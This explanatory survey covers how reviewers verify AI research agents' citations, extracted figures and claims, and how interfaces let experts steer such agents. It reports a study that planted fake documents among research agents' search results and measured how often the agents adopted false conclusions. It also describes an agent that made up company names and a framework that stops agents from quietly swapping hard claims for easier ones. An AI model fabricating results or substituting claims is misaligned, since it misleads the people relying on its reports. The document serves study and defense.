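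The lookups and the relevance judgment deserve different amounts of trust. A lookup can fail because the index is incomplete, but it won't accept a reference because the title sounds plausible, as a language model might. *Paper Pilot* (2026), another system for drafting papers, doesn't let language models write or verify bibliography entries. *PaperClaw* (2026) checks each entry by identifier in one index and by title in another, then labels it "verified", "mismatch", "not found" or "unknown". These labels are more useful to a reviewer than a pass or fail, since a mismatch may be a typing error in a real reference.

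PaperRaven, which Aaron Clauset released on November 12, 2026, applies the same idea to assembling a body of literature. As Torres describes it, a model proposes papers on a defined topic, and ordinary code looks up each DOI in OpenAlex and Crossref and rejects any paper it cannot confirm. The user receives a bibliography and a log of every decision to include or exclude a paper, with the reasoning.

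For a systematic review, the logged exclusions may be the most valuable part. Someone will probably notice an irrelevant paper on the list and remove it, but no one will see a relevant paper that the model rejected unless the log records it. The logged reasons need more caution than the decisions. If the model wrote "excluded because the patients were not randomized", the log proves that it gave this reason, but a reviewer still has to check whether it is true.

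Refusing every source a program can't confirm can also exclude real works. Books rarely have a DOI, and neither do most theses, reports, older papers and articles in many smaller journals (Meyer, 2026, *444 million new citations*). A historian who insists on one could miss much of the literature, though a medical reviewer would miss little. Programs can match references by title instead, but they make mistakes. On November 16, 2026, OpenAlex introduced a matcher that raised the share of references it links, among those to works it already holds, from 67% to 84%. In Meyer's check of a few thousand papers, 92% of the citations OpenAlex serves were right. A checker that relies on an index will therefore sometimes fail to find a real work, and sometimes find the wrong one. When a source is marked "not found", a person should check the library catalog before accusing the AI, or an author, of inventing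 it.

### When the citation exists but doesn't support the claim

The citation behind 0.62 would pass all these lookups, but the relation between the source and the claim is wrong. In *CitePrism*, Mahesh, Gowda and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help journal editors examine this relation across a whole manuscript.

For each reference, CitePrism extracts the citing sentence and the sentences on either side, then calculates a relevance score from 0 to 100. Sixty percent of the score comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, which is given these sentences and the abstracts of the manuscript and the cited work. The other 40% measures how similar the two abstracts are. Mahesh and colleagues chose these weights for the prototype without testing alternatives.

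In the audit view, the editor sees the manuscript beside a table of its citations, with scores and warning flags for retractions, missing DOIs, bibliographic details that don't match the index, and self-citations with low relevance. The editor can open the model's rationale for a score, compare it with the context and the bibliographic record, and override the score. The editor can also raise or lower a separate threshold that determines which citations the tool flags for inspection. But the editor has to document the final decision outside the tool, so anyone who later opens the audit may not learn why a flagged citation stayed in.

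The pilot covered one manuscript, a pavement engineering paper with 104 references. At a threshold of 17, CitePrism flagged every citation that human annotators had labeled irrelevant, along with some they had labeled relevant. Agreement with the annotators was a kappa of 0.429, well below the 0.70 among the reviewers of lung cancer trials. Mahesh and colleagues rightly present this as evidence of feasibility only, since a threshold that catches every irrelevant citation in one paper could miss many in another.

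A stronger model would probably improve the agreement, but a relevant source still might not support the claim that cites it. A trial of the drug is relevant to a sentence about the drug's effect even if the trial contradicts the sentence. Abstracts also seldom contain the table row that a reviewer needs. CitePrism might correctly give the citation for 0.62 a high relevance score, and the editor would move on to the next citation. The tool would have to compare the specific claim with the specific table cell to catch the error.

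### Checking that a tool tested the right claim

The same gap exists between a claim and a computation. Eigner and colleagues propose a framework to make it visible by splitting every check into a claim (what the author states), an artifact (the script, theorem or simulation that a tool runs) and a verdict on that artifact.

In Eigner and colleagues' framework, a person first states the claims and what would count as confirming them. The system freezes this list before any tool runs, so an agent that fails to confirm a difficult claim can't quietly replace it with an easier one. Each claim is then written separately for each tool from the frozen wording. Nobody may adapt one tool's code for another, because a single misreading would then spread to all of them and their agreement would mean little.

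Next, the AI translates each artifact back into a plain sentence, which the reviewer compares with the claim. In the running example, the frozen claim concerns all patients as randomized. An accurate back-translation might read "this script pools the hazard ratio for patients who completed treatment as planned", and the reviewer would spot the difference without knowing any code. This works only if the data file kept the row label. If the file contains 0.62 without a label, the AI can report only that the script pools 0.62.

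Each verdict is graded by the strength of its evidence. For mathematical claims, the grades are general proof, exact certificate (a concrete object that a tool can check with exact arithmetic), check on examples, and numerical evidence. A claim that a program has tested for a thousand values is graded as a check on examples, however convincing the result looks. Statistical claims can only be marked "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". Someone reviewing a long list of results can then see when two green ticks rest on quite different evidence.

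Eigner and colleagues ran the mathematical version on two claims on October 21, 2026. One was that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*, and all three tools proved it. The other was that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* at or above zero, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Only the author can say which reading was meant, and the system ran both as separate claims. Two of the tools refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. The third, MATLAB, found the right value but couldn't show that it was the maximum, so its verdict was inconclusive.

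After the tools have run, an audit compares the artifacts with the frozen claims. It includes a perturbation test, which changes one input at a time and repeats the check. If the result stays the same when it ought to change, the artifact never used that input. This would work well on the misread table. If the team changed 0.84 to 1.50 in a copy of the trial report and reran the extraction and pooling, the pooled ratio would stay at 0.86, showing that the row specified in the protocol had no influence on it. The agent might pick a different row on another run, so the team would need to repeat the test a few times.

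The last part of the framework is a record of who decided what. People decide at four fixed points, and a report on the collaboration lists every contribution that changed the next technical step, the scope or the conditions for acceptance. The report counts the person's corrections of the AI and the AI's corrections of the person, and it quotes the person's words exactly. It gives no overall percentage of AI work because, Eigner and colleagues argue, a conceptual correction and thousands of lines of generated code cannot be measured on the same scale. Such a record could show readers of a systematic review whether a person chose the patient population or only approved the finished estimate.

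Eigner and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the framework. In their implementation, the same AI writes the versions for all the tools, the back-translations and the audit. If it makes the same misreading each time, no comparison will reveal it. They suggest repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer. The two-claim run illustrates the procedure but doesn't evaluate it, and it left out the audit and the report on decisions. So nobody knows yet how many mismatches the framework would catch, or how much reviewer time it would take.

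### What the agent never found

An evidence trail starts from what an agent found. If the lung cancer review missed a trial because the agent searched for the drug's generic name and the paper used a development code, the trail for the pooled estimate will look complete and won't show that the trial is missing. It also won't show that the agent never opened a correction notice.

A log of the search queries helps a little, because a librarian can see that the development code is missing. PaperRaven's record of exclusions covers papers that the model rejected, but not papers it never proposed. CitePrism suggests up to three missing references per manuscript. A language model generates these, so an editor has to verify that they exist before deciding whether they belong.

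The team can test the search more directly by listing trials it already knows belong in the review, keeping the list from the agent, and counting how many the search returns. If the agent finds 18 of 20, it has probably missed others too. Known trials tend to be famous and therefore easier to find, so the real miss rate is likely higher than one in ten.

### When the sources are wrong

An agent can also report its sources accurately and still reach a false conclusion because a source is false. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how easily this happens. For each of 100 research tasks, they wrote a false conclusion and checked it against authoritative sources. They had a model generate credible-looking documents supporting these conclusions, and inserted the documents among the agents' search results. They tested two open-source research agents, DeerFlow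 and WebThinker, each running on three models. A report that mentioned the false conclusion counted as a failure only if it endorsed it.

Without any false documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one, 54.7% did. Adding more made little difference, with a peak of 61.0% at three. What the document looked like, and when it arrived, mattered more:

| The false document | Reports that adopted its conclusion |
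|---|---|
| Looked like a research paper | 61.0% |
| Looked like a social media post | 37.5% |
| Came from a high-authority institution | 61.0% |
| Came from a low-authority institution | 46.2% |
| Arrived before the research began | 40.5% |
| Arrived while the agent was gathering evidence | 44.2% |
| Arrived just before the agent wrote its report | 85.5% |

Even with a perfect evidence trail for these reports, a reviewer who clicked on the false conclusion would find the same claim in what looks like a paper from a respectable institute. The features that made the agents more likely to adopt the conclusion would probably reassure the reviewer too.

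Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access, including all three that ran the agents, had each classified it as misleading when asked to verify it. So the agents' models could recognize the documents as false, but the agents failed to use that ability. This suggests an interface in which the reviewer can send the two or three most important sources to a separate check, with the question "is this true?" instead of "does this match the report?"

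The two defenses in the experiment had mixed results. Without any defense, 60–76% of DeerFlow's reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. Telling the agent at the outset to verify its evidence lowered this to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. With both defenses, the range was 15–62%, and for one model the combination did worse than either defense alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection as the first, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

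The 54.7% describes what agents do once a false document is in their search results, not how often one appears there. The open-source systems also ran on models weaker than the best available in late 2026. Google's Gemini Deep Research did better with a single false document, adopting its conclusion in 27% of reports, but with three it adopted the false conclusion in 54%. In that test, the researchers supplied the documents as the user's own files, which an agent may have more reason to trust than a web page.

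Systematic reviewers already face this problem with fabricated trials. If the patients in the lung cancer trial were invented, a reviewer could trace 0.84 to the correct row, confirm the population and rerun the pooling, and the review would still contain a false result. To detect the fabrication, someone has to look at evidence the agent didn't cite, such as the trial's registration, the raw patient data, or results from another hospital that tried the drug.

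## Does seeing the evidence lead people to better judgements?

A link from 0.62 to its row in the results table gives a reviewer the chance to catch the mistake, but the reviewer still has to follow the link, understand the table and act on it. Experiments on explaining AI answers have had mixed results. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that this is because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, that is, check whether it is correct without working it out from scratch.

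Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI says there is a way through. A person who sees only this answer has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can trace it in seconds, and needs to solve only the mazes where the path runs into a wall. The pair can then do better than either alone, even if the AI is worse at mazes than the person. Knowing which parts of the maze influenced the AI wouldn't help the person check its answer. Fok and Weld therefore think that, for a single decision, being able to check the answer matters much more than faithfulness, which is whether an explanation truly describes how the AI reached its answer.

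They sorted 29 decision tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation made the answer checkable:

| | Tasks | Tasks with complementarity |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed checking | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation did not allow checking | 24 | 3 |

In those last three, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, even when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, which makes this striking pattern weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

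### Is checking cheaper than doing the work?

The argument depends on checking being faster than finding the answer. Let *s* be the time a reviewer needs to extract a figure unaided, *v* the time to check the AI's figure, and *p* the probability that the AI is right. A reviewer who checks every figure and redoes the wrong ones spends an average of *v* + (1 − *p*)*s* per figure. That saves time only if *v* is less than *ps*.

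Suppose extracting a hazard ratio by hand takes 20 minutes and the agent is right 95% of the time. With the right page open and the row highlighted, a check might take 2 minutes, for an average of 3 minutes per figure including the time to redo the wrong ones. If the agent names only the paper, the reviewer has to find the table and work out which row the protocol specifies. That might take 18 minutes, for an average of 19, which is one minute less than extracting the figure by hand.

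The evidence also has to settle the question. An agent can justify "exclude" by showing one failed criterion, such as a sentence saying that the patients were not randomized, but a reviewer has to check every criterion to confirm "include". No passage can prove that the search found everything. The maze has a similar asymmetry, because a path that hits a wall doesn't rule out another way through.

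Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI must say which is nearest. They suggest that drawing the path to one exit would hardly help, but drawing the shortest path to each of the three would. The same applies to the misread table, because a reviewer has to see both rows to choose between them.

Finally, the argument assumes that people will look at the evidence, which depends a lot on how the interface presents it.

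### Evidence on the same screen

In a study released in January 2026, Warren and colleagues asked 208 crowdworkers to each assess eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined, for example that a scone can contain a third of a day's recommended calories. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, had judged each claim true or false based on two short documents. Participants saw its verdict, its certainty as a percentage, an explanation, and two boxes they could click to open the documents. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

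One group read explanations of the AI's verdict, another read explanations of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a control group read only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty percentage. In each group, the AI was right on four claims and wrong on four, and its certainty was above 50% for two of each.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
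| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. Participants used a right prediction or declined a wrong one about 69% of the time. This isn't quite an accuracy score, because someone who chooses "do more research" hasn't said whether the claim is true. It also doesn't measure what the evidence contributed, since all three groups could open it.

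Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. They also rated both kinds of written explanation as more helpful than the bare restatement (3.8 and 3.9 against 3.3 on a five-point scale), although neither kind made them significantly better at choosing when to use the AI. The explanations may have saved some reading, since 83% of the control group opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the other two groups.

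Participants mentioned the AI's certainty in only 31% of decisions, but it affected their decisions more than that suggests. By design, the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, so its certainty was no guide to whether a prediction was correct. People still used 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that contains a later version of the study, adds an exploratory comparison. Participants went along with the AI 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence, compared with 64% when they didn't. Because the comparison combines right and wrong predictions, this could mean that the evidence exposed errors or that people who already distrusted the AI were more inclined to read the documents. Participants who trusted the system less did report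 using the evidence more.

In one example from the materials, the model labelled the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics as true, with 73% certainty, but according to the first document, not all of them do. The evidence could therefore help a careful reader reject the verdict. A stronger model would probably not contradict its own source so plainly, and its remaining errors would be harder to find.

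The same document promotes a company that sells plastic-free tea bags. A scholar would take that into account, but Warren and colleagues withheld the sources' identities from participants and asked them to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants looked for other signs of quality and gave more credit to documents with statistics.

The task was also unusually easy to do without the AI. In pilot sessions, participants who were asked whether each claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI's output, so the researchers changed the question to make them engage with it. Answering from scratch takes little more effort than checking when the evidence is two short passages, but much more when a team has 40 trial reports to read.

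### Sources that most people never open

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested what evidence adds by showing people some AI answers with it and some without. In August 2024, 308 American adults answered hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, both running GPT-4o, and made half of them wrong. Each participant saw every combination of right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources.

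| What came with the AI's answer | People's accuracy, AI right | People's accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether or not it was right. Sources led people to accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones, which suggests that they became better at telling the two apart. When shown only the answer, participants rejected 33% of the right answers and only 22% of the wrong ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. With sources but no explanation, they rejected 27% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, which is only slightly better than rejecting answers at random.

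Participants opened a source in only 22% to 28% of the cases where sources were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 37% if they opened a source, 24% if they saw links but didn't open any, and 20% if there were no links. This pattern fits the verifiability argument, but participants chose whether to look, and those who did may already have been more careful or more interested in the question.

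The results for people who left the links closed are harder to explain. Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources' credibility mattered more than their contents, which could explain why people accepted more of the right answers. But a list of respectable sources should also make a wrong answer more convincing, and these people accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than those who saw no links. The gap is under five percentage points, so it may be due to chance. If we take the three figures at face value, a little over half of the benefit on wrong answers came from the quarter of cases in which people opened a source.

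All the links in the experiment led to real pages, which were mostly relevant and accurate. The experiment therefore supports giving people good sources, but not adding citations regardless of their quality. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might do harm by making an answer look trustworthy.

The participants' ratings would have led a designer to the wrong conclusion. When an answer came with an explanation but no sources, participants rated how well the AI justified it at 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. They were also more confident in their own answers when they had an explanation, even if the AI had misled them.

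Contradictions in the explanations did help people notice errors. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. A contradiction gives readers a way to check the answer without opening a source. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random. An AI that writes more consistently will also give readers fewer of these clues.

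Which display is best depends on how accurate the AI is. With Theta, which was right half the time, sources alone gave the highest overall accuracy, at 52.6%. If people accepted right answers and wrong answers at the same rates as they did with Theta, but the AI was right 95% of the time, they would score about 71% with sources alone and 77% with sources and an explanation. At those rates, adding the explanation becomes better once the AI's accuracy passes about 57%. Every display would still leave people far below the 95% they could get by always agreeing, though they would probably learn to accept more answers from a better AI.

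Fok and Weld raise a related objection to the usual definition of overreliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person is sensible to accept the AI's answer, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would judge reliance by whether the person or the AI was expected to do better. That is a reasonable rule for a reviewer who can't check a figure, but it doesn't help find the wrong figures, and someone needs to find any that could change the review's conclusion.

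### Analysis steps compared with code

Many scholarly claims rest on a calculation, so there may be no source passage to open. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot for analyzing records of website visits. When a user points at a number in its answer, a panel lists the steps behind it, such as "select mobile users", "select South Africa" and "count who reached checkout". The panel also shows each step's result, and the user doesn't have to read any code.

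The researchers ran two experiments with 90 people each, all with jobs related to data analysis. Participants rated the accuracy of ten statements on a scale from −3 to +3. A third saw the statements alone, a third saw them beside the code and its output, and a third saw the panel of steps. All ten statements were correct in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second.

| Average rating | Statement alone | With code | With steps |
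|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, correct statements | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Experiment 2, correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Experiment 2, wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

The −2.17 for the panel comes from an experiment in which the researchers had marked each wrong claim in red, along with the place where it disagreed with the analysis. The experiment therefore tested a fact-checking tool that had already found the errors. It shows that people believed the red marks, but it doesn't show whether they would have found the errors by reading the steps. The first experiment doesn't test this either, because every statement in it was true.

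Showing people the code is a fairer test because nothing in it pointed to the errors. People who saw the code rated correct statements well above wrong ones, while those who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones slightly above the correct ones. Just over half of the people given code in the second experiment were beginners or had no coding experience, so the code seems to have helped even though many of them could barely read it.

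Two of the wrong statements resemble the misread hazard ratio. In one, the chatbot reported that email brings in 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70, but the analysis had left out the age filter, so 45% was the figure for all ages. Like 0.62, it was a correct result for the wrong population. A reader checking the code has to notice that a line is missing. One participant given code concluded that the insights seemed accurate because they mostly matched the outputs. A list of plain steps might make the missing filter easier to notice. An experiment could test this by showing the steps without the red marks.

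Law and colleagues note that they measured how accurate the statements seemed, not whether people made better decisions. Someone who doubts the 45% figure may still not know the correct one.

### Historians and ancient inscriptions

Before AI arrived, scholars already restored, placed and dated damaged inscriptions by looking for parallels, which are inscriptions with similar wording, purpose or cultural setting. An AI that retrieves parallels gives them a kind of evidence they already know how to judge.

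The first well-known test of AI help in this field predates today's language model agents. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) presented Ithaca, a model for Greek inscriptions. Historians restored missing text with 25% accuracy on their own, Ithaca with 62%, and historians using Ithaca with 72%. The verifiability argument suggests a reason for this clear complementarity. Thinking of the missing words is hard, but a historian can quickly check whether Ithaca's suggestions fit the grammar, the gap and the usual formulas.

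Aeneas, the model for Latin inscriptions that dated the *Res Gestae*, builds on Ithaca and also retrieves parallels. In *Contextualizing Ancient Texts with Generative Neural Networks*, Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2025) tested it with historians who used its output as a starting point for their research. Particle.news' *Open-Source Aeneas AI Empowers Historians to Reconstruct, Date and Localize Latin Inscriptions* puts the number of historians at 23 and the model's own accuracy in naming the Roman province at 72%.

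The historians found the retrieved parallels useful in 90% of cases, and their confidence in the main tasks rose by 44%. Historians with Aeneas were better at restoring texts and working out where they came from than either historians or Aeneas alone. Assael and colleagues do not claim this improvement for dating the texts.

The usefulness and confidence figures concern the parallels, but they are the historians' own ratings, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment confidence also rose when people were wrong. The accuracy gains are for Aeneas as a whole, which offers predictions along with the parallels. A historian could improve just by copying the predictions of a more accurate model. But copying can't explain why historians using Aeneas outperformed the model alone, so they must have contributed some judgment of their own. The parallels may have helped them do so, but these headline results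 don't show how much. Measuring that requires comparing historians who see only the parallels with historians who also see the predictions.

The parallels are not fully independent evidence either, because the same network chooses them and makes the predictions. If Aeneas wrongly attributes a text from Dalmatia to Gaul, it may also retrieve parallels from Gaul, and the historian would see a wrong answer that appears well supported. Parallels can make one date or province more plausible than another, but they can't settle the question the way a table row settles a hazard ratio. A historian has to decide how much weight they deserve.

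### From lay people to experts

Experts should get more out of the same evidence, because checking an answer requires knowing what a correct one looks like. An experienced reviewer who saw both rows of the lung cancer table would know which one the protocol meant and could supply the right figure, while a crowdworker probably wouldn't know which row to use. Fok and Weld give an example in which two people use an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time, and both can tell perfectly when it is wrong. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82% with the AI's help, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Their results differ because they have to find a better answer themselves after rejecting the AI's.

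The results from laypeople also seem too optimistic for scholarship for other reasons. The evidence in these experiments was short, and the questions had agreed answers. A referee may need an hour to check one claim against its sources, and two referees may still disagree about it. Experts also have their own views, and might look up the evidence mainly when they dislike the verdict. Warren and colleagues call for studies with domain experts, who may use explanations differently from crowdworkers.

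Kim and colleagues found that explanations increase agreement with both right and wrong answers. This probably holds in part for experts, who also judge by fluency when they are short of time. But the size of the effect in people who couldn't answer the questions unaided is weak evidence of its size in people who could.

The biggest difference may be how often the AI is wrong. It was wrong half the time in two of these experiments and on four statements out of ten in another, so participants who checked soon had a reason to keep checking. Suppose a reviewer has 400 figures from an agent that is right 95% of the time, and each check takes 2 minutes. Checking them all would take about 13 hours, with all but 40 minutes spent on correct figures. Participants in these online experiments worked for 15 to 30 minutes, so the results don't show whether people would still be opening the evidence by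 the tenth hour.

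## How can an expert direct the system's searches and tools while it works?

A reviewer who can step in during the run can correct the misread 0.62 before later steps use it and tell the agent which patients to look for in the remaining trials. Designers have built several interfaces for this since 2024. Their studies mostly measure how much people like the controls and seldom measure whether the results improve.

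### The control loop

A working agent has a plan and a body of evidence, and it goes round the same loop until it finishes:

1. It picks an action, such as a search or a file to open, based on the plan and what it has found so far.
2. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result.
3. The agent adds the result to the evidence, often with notes of its own.
4. It revises the plan if the result gives it a reason to.

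Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *InterDeepResearch*, describe the loop with two equations:

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*A*ₜ, *I*ₜ), where *f* is either the agent or the user

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {*i*ₜ₊₁}

*A*ₜ is the list of actions so far, *I*ₜ is the information gathered so far, and *i*ₜ₊₁ is the newest piece of information. In the first equation, either the agent or the user can choose the next action based on the same history, so the user steers the system by choosing an action.

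In the second equation, information only accumulates, which is awkward for an expert who wants the agent to stop using something, such as a retracted trial. Of the 15 people who tried Pan and colleagues' system, one asked to be able to delete parts of the earlier context, and another asked to be able to edit earlier information directly.

### What has to be redone after each change

A person can act on the loop at several points. In the lung cancer review, the consequences would be roughly these:

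| What the reviewer does | Example | What has to be redone |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the plan | Adds "use figures for all randomized patients" | Every extraction the new rule affects, then the pooling |
| Rewrites a query | Adds the drug's development code | The search, the screening of new records, extraction from any new trials, the pooling |
| Excludes a source | Removes a retracted trial | Notes based on that trial, the pooling, any sentence that cites it |
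| Chooses a tool | Switches to a program that keeps table labels | Extractions made with the old tool, then the pooling |
| Runs a command | Reruns the pooling script with the right weights | Whatever uses the script's output |
| Returns to an earlier step | Reopens the decision to include a trial | Everything that depended on that decision |

A reviewer can easily exclude a source but leave behind the agent's notes on it, which would still shape the conclusion because agents tend to work from their notes. InterDeepResearch, for example, replaces the full text of a web page with a pointer once the agent has written notes on it, which saves space in the model's context.

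The simplest way to handle a change is to rerun everything after it, but this can do too much or too little. Suppose the agent extracts data from 40 trials in order, and the reviewer corrects one figure in the tenth. Only the pooled ratio and the text that quotes it need updating. Rerunning the remaining 30 extractions wastes time, and an agent that makes some of its mistakes at random may now misread a table it got right before. But if the reviewer changes the rule about which patients to use, the first nine trials also need rechecking, and rerunning only the later steps would miss them. A dependency graph handles both cases by identifying which steps a change affects. The software should also lock any value a person has set so that a rerun can't overwrite it.

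### Editing the plan during a run

ResearStudio, an open-source research agent (Yang and Weng, 2025), keeps its plan in a to-do list that the user can edit. One part of the system writes the plan and another carries it out, while a web page shows each action, file change and tool call as it happens. Pausing stops all calls to the models. The user can then change the plan, correct a data file or script, run their own commands, or return to an earlier snapshot before resuming. In the lung cancer review, someone could pause after the extraction, change 0.62 to 0.84 in the data file, add the rule about randomized patients to the plan, and resume before the pooling script runs.

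Yang and Weng tested ResearStudio only on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps and tools to answer, and they ran it without human intervention. It answered about 70% correctly (70.91% in the text, 69.70% in the results table), compared with 67.36% for OpenAI's research agent. So an agent with these controls can perform well when nobody uses them. Yang and Weng did no user study, and they acknowledge that they haven't measured what human intervention adds.

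Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) divides the steps of a plan between the agent and the researcher. It works inside a document editor and borrows from computational notebooks, in which scientists run code one block at a time and see the output below each block. The researcher highlights a question, picks one of the plans the agent proposes, and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. The run stops when it reaches one of the researcher's steps. After a search step, the researcher can delete irrelevant papers or add missing ones, and the next step uses the edited list. If the researcher rewrites a step so that later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them. Some participants wanted to keep the old steps because the outputs of those steps were still useful.

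In late 2024, 16 computer science researchers used Cocoa for one question from their own projects and a chat window for another. Both ran the same agent on GPT-4o, and each session lasted about 25 minutes.

| Median rating out of 5 | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer | 3 | 4 |
| Easy to use | 4.5 | 4 |
| Useful | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Only the difference in steering was significant. Participants felt more in control but didn't find the results significantly more useful, and nobody scored the results for accuracy. Feng and colleagues point out that usefulness also depends on things outside the system, such as how much someone had already thought about the question.

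Participants spent 54% of the session inspecting output in the chat condition and 34% in Cocoa. Feng and colleagues see this as a welcome shift from passive reading to active work. It might also mean that people who were busy rearranging steps read less of the agent's findings. Deciding between these readings would require knowing in which condition people caught more errors.

Most participants in the lab gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven of them later used Cocoa for a week on real projects and did more of the work themselves, including close reading, developing arguments and deciding what was new about an idea. A short lab session may therefore understate how much experts want to do on their own.

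Magentic-UI, a web agent that Microsoft Research released in 2025, also lets people edit the plan before it starts and take over the browser partway through.

### Redirecting a search

InterDeepResearch gives the user three linked views of a run: a chat log of each action, a graph of which actions depended on which, and cards with the full text of what the agent found. The user can stop the agent at any time, quote something it found earlier and give a new instruction. They can also select a sentence and ask where it came from. A second AI agent then works backward through the graph until it reaches the original sources. This agent is also a language model, so its account may be wrong.

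Pan and colleagues illustrate the system with a headhunter who wants a list of Chinese founders in one batch of startups. The agent gathers names from scattered websites. She suspects that a complete list of the companies exists, so she stops the agent and tells it to look for that first. Later she notices a run of "file not found" errors, checks the list, and discovers that the agent has been making up company names. She tells it to follow the list strictly. She could catch this mistake because the agent got errors when it tried to open pages for companies that didn't exist. A hazard ratio taken from the wrong row wouldn't produce an error message, so a reviewer watching the same kind of display could easily miss it.

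Fifteen frequent users of research agents tried the system on a task from a prepared set and on one of their own. They rated it 4.8 out of 5 for making the process clear and 4.4 for flexible steering. Pan and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't report whether the answers were right. They ran their two benchmarks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without user intervention.

Deep Cognition, described by Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1*, has similar controls. Users can pause it, choose among its proposed queries, point it to particular papers or websites, and edit the draft report. Thirteen graduate students worked with it for up to 30 minutes on a question of their own, then put the same question to research agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google's Gemini was the strongest competitor:

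| Average rating out of 5 | Deep Cognition | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping in during the run | 4.69 | 3.77 |
| Fine-grained control | 4.73 | 3.27 |
| Organization of the report | 4.38 | 4.31 |
| Coverage | 4.00 | 4.46 |
| Relevance | 3.77 | 4.62 |
| Helpfulness | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Surprisingly, people rated a report they had steered as less relevant than one they hadn't. Gemini may have been the better agent. Deep Cognition's reports averaged 2.5 across six measures of quality when nobody interacted with the system and 4.1 when the students did, so steering may have brought a weaker system close to a stronger one. But the students were rating reports they had helped to make, which probably raised the 4.1 average.

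Ye and colleagues also ran a small test with right and wrong answers, using 22 difficult Chinese-language questions that require web browsing:

| Arrangement | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Deep Cognition alone | 9 |
| With four people of middle-school-level knowledge | 10 |
| With four people at graduate level | 16 |
| Gemini's research agent alone | 9 |
| OpenAI's research agent alone | 9 |

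Among studies of these research systems, this one has the most direct evidence that steering can make answers more accurate, and it suggests that the benefit depends heavily on who steers. But the difference was only six or seven questions, with four people in each group. Ye and colleagues also don't report how many questions the graduates could have answered with an ordinary search engine, so readers can't tell whether the graduates and the agent achieved complementarity.

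The students in the rating study steered the agent most when clarifying the question, supplying sources they already knew and redirecting the browsing. They mostly left it alone while it reasoned and summarized web pages. One student said they would assume the AI could find the useful information in a page. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but the page reading these users left to the agent includes tasks like copying a hazard ratio from a table.

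### Intermediate outputs as controls

*HiPaper* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a literature review tool in which users steer the AI by acting on its intermediate results. The AI suggests keywords, which the user accepts or rejects. It sorts the retrieved papers into topics, and the user saves good papers in up to three collections called Knowledge Pockets. The AI then answers questions using only papers the user has added to the chat. The user can remove a paper to change what the next answer can draw on, without writing an instruction. The system holds only abstracts, so it could help a team choose trials but not read their results tables.

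Jia and colleagues had 14 computer science PhD students use HiPaper for up to 25 minutes on a familiar topic and up to 25 minutes on an unfamiliar one. For each topic, the students had to identify three themes and choose representative papers. On familiar topics, they collected papers early and then compared them. On unfamiliar topics, they kept returning to search because what they learned from the AI's first summaries changed what they wanted to look for. They also rated the search support higher on unfamiliar topics (5.36 against 4.83 out of 7), although this was the only one of five such ratings to differ significantly. The researchers didn't compare HiPaper with another tool or assess the quality of the reviews.

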